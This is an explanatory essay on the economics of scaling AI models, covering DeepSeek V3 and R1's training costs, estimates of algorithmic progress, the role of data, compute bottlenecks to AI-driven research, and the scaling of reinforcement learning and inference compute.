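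A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of sparse models fades at large scale. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the study's use of a fixed dataset. For the same total compute, a sparse model does best if it uses less compute per token and trains on more text. At 10²² FLOP, the optimal number of training tokens under their equations is about 1.8 times that for a dense model, so a laboratory that switches to mixture of experts to save compute will reach the limits of its data sooner. Tian and colleagues counted only operations, leaving out memory and communication between chips, and their sparse model needs nearly three times as much memory as the dense model it matched.

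These results fit poorly with the formula attributed to DeepSeek. V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, even though the product of model size, data and compute is about 7 times larger for Llama if model size (N) means total parameters, and over 100 times larger if it means active parameters.

### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had trained from V3 using reinforcement learning. R1 drew far more public attention than V3 had, and the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Many investors apparently reasoned that if a Chinese company could train a leading model for under $6 million, other companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

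That argument has two weak steps. It compares the cost of one training run with other companies' total spending, which also pays for research, failed experiments and serving customers. It also assumes that laboratories want a model of a certain quality and will stop buying chips once they can train it cheaply.

Within days, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed both steps in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling and argued that V3 was in line with an expected fall in costs. Willison (2025), in a blog post of 29 January that links to the essay, notes that Amodei co-wrote the 2020 scaling study. Amodei was also running a competitor of DeepSeek and arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

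### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. A model trained roughly a year after GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should then cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be somewhat weaker than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, so one-eighth of their cost would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was therefore, at best, about as cheap as the trend predicted.

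Outsiders can't check two of the numbers in the calculation, because Amodei gave no exact cost for Claude and estimated the factor of two for V3's weakness himself. DeepSeek's tests offer little support for that estimate. V3 trailed Claude at repairing real software, but it beat Claude on five of the seven programming tests and GPT-4o on most of the tests in the report. The result depends even more on the assumed rate of progress. Amodei mentions that a 2020 study by his team found that better algorithms brought gains of only 1.68 times a year. That figure left out hardware and efficient use of chips, and he thought progress had sped up since, but at that rate V3 would have been well ahead of the trend.

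V3 also looks exceptional next to Llama 3.1 405B, partly because Meta chose a dense design when the more efficient mixture-of-experts design was already available. V3 used a tenth of Llama's compute. Llama was only about five months older, so if efficiency improves fourfold a year, V3 should have needed a little over half. V3 used half as much compute as Qwen2.5, which looks like an ordinary improvement. Amodei seems right that V3 did not overturn the economics of training, but he was too confident in ruling out that it was ahead of the trend.

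His objection to comparing one run with a company's budget is stronger. He cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were 4% of the total and would have cost around $40 million to buy. All 50,000 together could in principle have supplied V3's chip-hours in under two and a half days, so most of DeepSeek's computing capacity must then have gone to research, other models and users.

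### What laboratories do with the savings

Amodei responded to the fear that demand for chips would fall by arguing that AI companies spend their savings on stronger models. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a given result. A company that had planned to spend $100 million could now get the same model for $50 million, or spend the full $100 million on a better one. If the better model is worth much more to customers, the company will keep its budget or increase it.

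DeepSeek had already found a way to train with less compute, then trained a larger model on more text. Its previous model, V2, introduced the compressed attention memory and used the same kind of experts as V3. According to *The DeepSeek Series*, V2 was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. At Zhao and colleagues' figure of 155 billion operations per token, that comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 took about three times as much.

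Spending on AI chips and data centres kept rising in 2025 and 2026, contrary to the forecast that had driven down Nvidia's shares. By 2026 DeepSeek itself was hiring engineers for data centres with tens of thousands of chips. The increase fits Amodei's account, but it doesn't prove that efficiency was the cause. Laboratories were also starting to use much more compute for reinforcement learning and for running models for users, so they might have bought more chips even if training methods had not improved.

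Some evidence also suggests that DeepSeek would have used more chips for V3 if it could. The network that Zhao and colleagues designed for V3's training could connect up to 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000, citing policy and regulatory constraints. They also explain several design choices, including the limit of four machines per token, as ways to cope with the H800's slower links, although Amodei denied that export controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

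## 2025 and 2026: how far better algorithms can replace compute

DeepSeek-V3 needed a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for a comparable model, but this is only one comparison. To track methods across the whole field, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become three times as efficient since last year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods. DeepSeek's formula has no factor for this gain.

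Researchers measure how far better algorithms can replace compute by fixing a level of performance and comparing the compute that developers needed to reach it in different years. They usually call the result algorithmic progress, but it also includes the effect of better training data, since models need less compute when they learn more from each token.

### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, which is the efficiency gain of 1.68 times a year that Amodei mentioned in his essay on DeepSeek. The result depends on how much compute AlexNet's training wasted. If its developers had stopped after 62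 passes through their images, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the standard reference. It fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3. The paper estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period.

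Their model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, objected that this is false and could bias the estimate in either direction. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, calls the objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. He still thinks "several times a year" is about right, partly because of simple comparisons between models. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Measured against the trend for other GPT models, this improvement implies algorithmic progress of two to five times a year.

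*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because one is the pre-training estimate above, another is a guess by Amodei, and the last comes from the falling price of running open models, which is a different quantity.

### Six times a year or sixty

In the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues also estimated efficiency. They assumed that a model's capability score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute F:

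capability = k log F + b

Here k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method, and there was enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168, using natural logarithms. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get one year's improvement in b from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

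The estimate is based on twelve models and is very sensitive to k, because k appears in an exponent. The first two Llama families imply gains of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 alone implies 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Following the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9.

Weeks later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave a still higher estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. Aaron Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on a public index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he picked out every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so, and fitted a line through them. The median line implied that the compute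 needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. When he averaged the lines, weighting each by how reliable he judged it to be, the estimate was 57-fold.

The individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest is misleading. xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, using an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. The difference came from xAI using compute inefficiently rather than from any great discovery during that week.

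Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of Ho and colleagues' paper, suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher reran the analysis without them and again got a median of 16, with a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so they need more compute each time somebody uses them, which offsets some of the savings from training.

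Scher's comparison of two Qwen models from Alibaba partly answers the point about reasoning. The newer model came out seven and a half months later and beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run. Scher also found that the base models, before any training in reasoning, were about equal, so a roughly tenfold saving remains even without the long answers. His overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and Shah agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

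### Catching up is easier than leading

They used "this kind of progress" to mean catching up, which is reaching a level that some model has already reached. A developer who is catching up has help that the leader doesn't, because it can train a smaller model on the answers of an existing strong one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a Google model named BERT and used 3% of the compute. Researchers usually leave out the stronger model's compute, so the saving looks like an improvement in method. Epoch AI also points out that distillation cannot produce a model better than the best one already trained.

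Mertens and colleagues found a large gap between the two kinds of progress in a single dataset. From 2023 to early 2025, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. But growth in compute alone could account for the entire rise in the best models' scores. They also measured a 7.5-fold gain shared across the field, which is a little over threefold a year and close to the older estimate for pre-training.

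Their ranking of developers fits the same pattern. Microsoft came out 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Few people would conclude that Microsoft was 26 times better than DeepSeek at building language models. Microsoft's best-known models, the Phi series, are small and learned largely from synthetic text.

Progress at the frontier matters more than the catch-up rate for whether scale is the main path to AGI, because a model has to exist before anyone can distil it. The catch-up rate affects how long a leader's advantage lasts and how many others can soon afford the same ability.

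### What share of progress comes from efficiency

Suppose training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If efficiency grows g-fold, effective compute grows 5g-fold. Because growth rates multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, so the share that comes from efficiency is

log g / (log g + log 5)

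| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 5 times | 0% |
| 3 (the older estimate) | 15 times | 41% |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 30 times | 53% |
| 50 (high end of their range) | 250 times | 71% |

Efficiency supplies more than half of the growth only if it improves faster than compute grows, which here means more than fivefold a year. One of the two best-known central estimates is above that threshold and the other is below it, but neither is precise enough to show whether efficiency contributes more than compute. A different method, based on Ho and colleagues' own capability scores, gives a similar result. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and would have gained an estimated 0.3 if compute had not grown.

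*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same calculation to forecast effective compute. It multiplies annual factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to a tenfold increase per year. The calculation treats these factors as independent, which implies that algorithms would still provide a threefold gain each year if spending stopped growing.

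### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and concluded that it fails for most of the progress between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a model and measure the effect. In a small transformer, they varied features that developers had improved over the years, such as how the model tracks word order and the procedure that updates its parameters, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the effects partly overlapped.

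Gundlach and colleagues then included generous estimates from other studies for three improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brought the total to a factor of 76. The 2024 study's figure was 22,000, so a factor of 290 remained unexplained.

They found most of it by repeating the comparison at several sizes. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as a/C^α with an old method and as b/C^β with a new one. Setting the two equal shows that the new method cuts the compute needed by a factor proportional to

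C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the old method's compute. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale, as Hestness and colleagues had found for older network designs. But if β is a third larger than α, the saving grows with the fourth root of C, so it becomes ten times as large whenever compute grows 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. A modern transformer and one stripped of most later refinements improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased, so those refinements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one.

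Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also helps more at larger scale, because the two rules recommend similar models at small compute budgets and very different ones at large budgets. The following results extend all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 times |
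| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. It could come from better data and tokenisation, many small inventions, or errors in the measured exponents.

On this account, efficiency seemed to improve smoothly mainly because compute budgets grew smoothly. After developers adopted the transformer, it gave them a larger saving each time they trained a bigger model. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. If mixture-of-experts transformers are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to dense transformers. This is because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models need half as much compute as dense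 ones at every scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a budget that a hobbyist could afford, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law.

If they are right, the 0.3 units a year that Ho and colleagues expected with frozen compute is too high, because part of that gain came from the transformer's growing advantage. Ho and colleagues wrote that k might change as methods improve, but they didn't have enough data to test this.

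These numbers are uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 comes from extrapolating to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the total came out different, but the two large changes still accounted for most of it. The constant factor of two for mixture of experts is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models grows with the compute budget and is perhaps five times larger than that for a run of V3's size. If so, recent progress was faster than this account allows but even more dependent on scale.

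Algorithms also mattered. Without the transformer, the same compute budgets would have produced much weaker models, though the transformer would have been only a modest improvement without those budgets. When a gain depends on both, it can't be divided into a share for each. This fits the looser reading of DeepSeek's formula, in which each input makes the others more valuable, much better than it fits the idea that clever methods can replace missing chips.

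### How much of it is better data

Anson Ho raises another doubt about the large estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold each year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and V3's mixture of experts and modified attention hardly seem enough to explain that gap. Beren Millidge had offered an explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which is that developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and partly synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. He also sees signs that changes to the algorithms themselves, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, are contributing more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

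Patel and Han tested the idea in September 2026 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

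Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, multiplying separate improvements overstates the combined gain.

A rate of 1.57 is about half the older estimate of 3, and the small scale of the experiment may explain much of the difference. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most because their capacity is limited, while large models can still learn from a lot of mediocre text. They also think that compute savings understate the value of work on recipes, since much of that work keeps very large training runs from breaking down, which experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot detect. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The Pile, which is rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, looked worse than the much smaller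 2019 collection, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

Even so, if most of the saving comes from choosing text well, then part of what people call algorithmic progress depends on a limited supply of text. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, and selecting from it again can bring only limited gains.

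### Whether the search for better algorithms needs compute

Better methods could still replace chips if discovering them took little compute. A laboratory short of compute would then hire more researchers, or run AI systems that do research, to find those methods.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides past inventions into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly when a lot of compute is used. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention (in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones) in the compute-dependent group. The inventions that help at any scale include layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. The largest reductions in compute came from the compute-dependent group.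 Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the transformer's original translation experiments that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50.

They also trained small language models at two sizes. Together, the inventions that help at every scale cut the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones, so a laboratory that judged ideas only by small trials would have rejected them. In a summary for Epoch AI, a member of the team concluded that the biggest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

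What counts as a large model has changed over time, however. The bigger of the two original transformers took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. At the speed DeepSeek's chips sustained while training V3, one chip could repeat that run in about 19 hours. Testing the most important invention in the field therefore took little compute by today's standards, and the transformer already beat its rivals at that size. Finding out which of many promising ideas will still work at the scale of a leading model takes much more compute. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small models and fail in large ones.

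DeepSeek's experience supports the same conclusion. Its researchers are among the best at saving compute, yet Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute. They treat research output as a function of research compute K and labour L:

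F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ is the relative importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight and start at one unit each. If σ = 2, a hundred times as many researchers raise output about 30-fold on the same chips. If σ = 0.5, they slightly less than double it, and no number of researchers could raise it further than double.

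Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies shifted strongly towards it, as they would if the two were good substitutes. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee, so σ is about 2.6 and researchers can replace compute fairly well.

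Their other model measures compute by how many experiments close to the size of the company's largest models it could run, assuming that only such experiments show what works at the frontier. The largest models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. Companies spent more and more on these experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace them with researchers. The estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

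The data are too limited to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation behind that estimate, so the equation's very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for it.

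The answer matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would take over AI research and improve their own methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu find this plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set it off. Whitfill and Wu consider that unlikely.

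Theorists have since added these limits to their models without measuring them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate bottlenecks, and cites Gundlach and colleagues on training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) says its model doesn't describe when a shortage of training or experimental compute would stop the process. Anson Ho now thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before he studied scale-dependent gains, but he doesn't rule it out, mainly because of data. If better training data can raise ability without larger training runs, AI researchers might produce it on the chips that laboratories already have.

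## Late 2024 to 2026: compute moves to reinforcement learning and to running models

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, told an AI conference in Vancouver that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end". According to *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, his reason was that the industry was running out of new text. Low (2024) describes a slide on which Sutskever argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because there is only one internet. Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI. The Decoder noted that people can copy data, unlike oil, though a model gains little from its fortieth reading of the same text.

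Sutskever thought the existing data could still take the field further, and he did not predict that progress would stop. But extra compute for pre-training brings smaller returns once new text runs out, so laboratories with growing stocks of chips need other uses for them. The two main ones have been reinforcement learning and inference, which means running a finished model.

In November 2025 Sutskever went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said an age of research had returned, with much bigger computers. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, but he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements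 but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Sutskever thinks today's models lack the ability to generalise. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and another who does almost as well after 100. He likened today's models to the first student, and he expects the second to have the better career. He has a stake in this view because he describes his company as one for the age of research.

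### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and many people took it as evidence that gains from pre-training were slowing. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) described enormous costs and diminishing returns. Kahn's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025), in Fortune, said the model already lagged behind its competitors. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) show why. They compare the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a smaller model that reasons at length before answering.

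| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, scoring 62.5% to 38.2% on short factual questions. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and fixing software. GPT-4.5 was also so expensive to run that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers.

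In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and its scores were on or above the trend. This is good evidence against the claim that scaling had stopped working, but the comparison doesn't account for two years of better methods. If efficiency had tripled each year, GPT-4.5 should have had about 90 times GPT-4's effective compute, so scores near those expected from a tenfold increase would be somewhat disappointing.

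OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5, in August 2025. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. It attributes this to the returns from post-training (the stages after pre-training, including reinforcement learning). Until late 2024, most developers had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training spending at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

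That does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, experiments and training problems it needed to do so. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

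### o1: training and thinking time

OpenAI had demonstrated the new methods in September 2024 with o1, a model it trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before each answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through this training to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

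The announcement included two charts of accuracy on AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students. One showed how accuracy changed as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other as the trained model used more compute on each problem. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which fits Altman's formula. But OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute it had used.

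Developers can also increase inference compute by running the model many times on the same problem. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. With 1,000 attempts and a second model to rank them, it reached 93%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9% to 13%, because voting cannot help much when most attempts are wrong. Extra inference compute therefore helped more after reinforcement learning than before it.

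o1's gains over GPT-4o varied by subject and task. On the GPQA science questions, the score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Human judges preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. OpenAI did not publish o1's training method. In January 2025, *T1*, a paper on an openly published model, showed both kinds of scaling on AIME.

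### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's R1, released the same month, made the method itself public. Its training repeats a short cycle, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe in detail. The model first writes a group of answers to one problem, each with its own chain of thought. A program then scores every answer by a fixed rule, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the model's code on a set of tests. The training procedure compares each score r with the rest of the group:

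advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the parameters to make all tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and all tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps chance results in one group from altering the model too much.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success on a hard problem therefore gets a large advantage. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method needs problems that the model can solve some of the time, and these run out as the model improves.

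Older versions of reinforcement learning trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt was going. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which needs less compute but gives no feedback until an answer is complete. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that a good estimate partway through would let a model abandon a hopeless approach a thousand steps earlier. He expects such estimates to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks training without them can reach the same results more slowly.

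The training was cheap. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 H800 GPU hours for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. That is 3.75% of the GPU hours used to pre-train V3, and would cost $200,000 at the $2 hourly rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. The figure leaves out R1's further training.

### A curve with a ceiling

Pre-training had scaling laws by 2020, but reinforcement learning for language models had no equivalent until Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran experiments totaling more than 400,000 chip-hours to find one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. For each update, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems. Every 100 updates, the team measured the model's accuracy on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set.

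The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first half of the longest run, which used 100,000 chip-hours, and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same points put the ceiling at 100%, and starting the fit slightly later lowered that to 74%.

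For this run B was 1.7, so going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes about five times the compute. At ten times C_mid the model has made 98% of the gain, and further training on the same problems adds almost nothing.

The team then varied the method to see which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model reach it sooner.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
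| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per update | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A newer formula for the update | Higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
| Writing new answers while training continues | Faster, with nearly the same ceiling |
| Different ways of normalising the scores | Little difference |
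| More answers per problem but fewer problems | Little difference |

The arithmetic matters because some chips generate the answers while others update the model, and the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can distort it. But once the team had combined its best choices into one recipe, reversing either the arithmetic change or the update formula change barely affected the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. The effects in those two rows therefore depend on the rest of the recipe. Model size had a large effect. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

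Pre-training also has a limit, but the text sets it and it is the same for every laboratory, while the ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on the model and the method. Reinforcement learning also approaches its ceiling much faster. In the corrected Chinchilla equation, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Late in a reinforcement-learning run with B at 1.7, it removes 98% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The curves of different reinforcement-learning methods can also cross, so the method that leads in a small trial may finish lower. By contrast, Hestness and colleagues had found nearly parallel lines for different network designs.

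This comparison makes reinforcement learning look more limited than it may be. Chinchilla's law describes what happens when a laboratory increases model size and data along with compute, but Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed during each run. A pre-training run that reread the same text many times would also level off. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that covers both model size and the problems used for training.

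The ceiling is also hard to detect in advance. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), the plateau typically appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers. Several teams therefore use a simpler law with no ceiling, in which the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. This law and the one with a ceiling both fit the measured range almost perfectly. Both gave good predictions of mathematics scores at up to twice the compute in the fitted range, but they were less reliable for programming and planning, which are closer to what AI agents do.

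### Ord's argument about cost

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this kind of scaling is close to its practical limit. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts, each of which seemed to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute. At half the slope, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

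One cause is that the model gets little feedback. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, each update uses 768 answers of up to 14,336 tokens each, or up to 11 million tokens in total, but the grader only marks each answer right or wrong. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training does.

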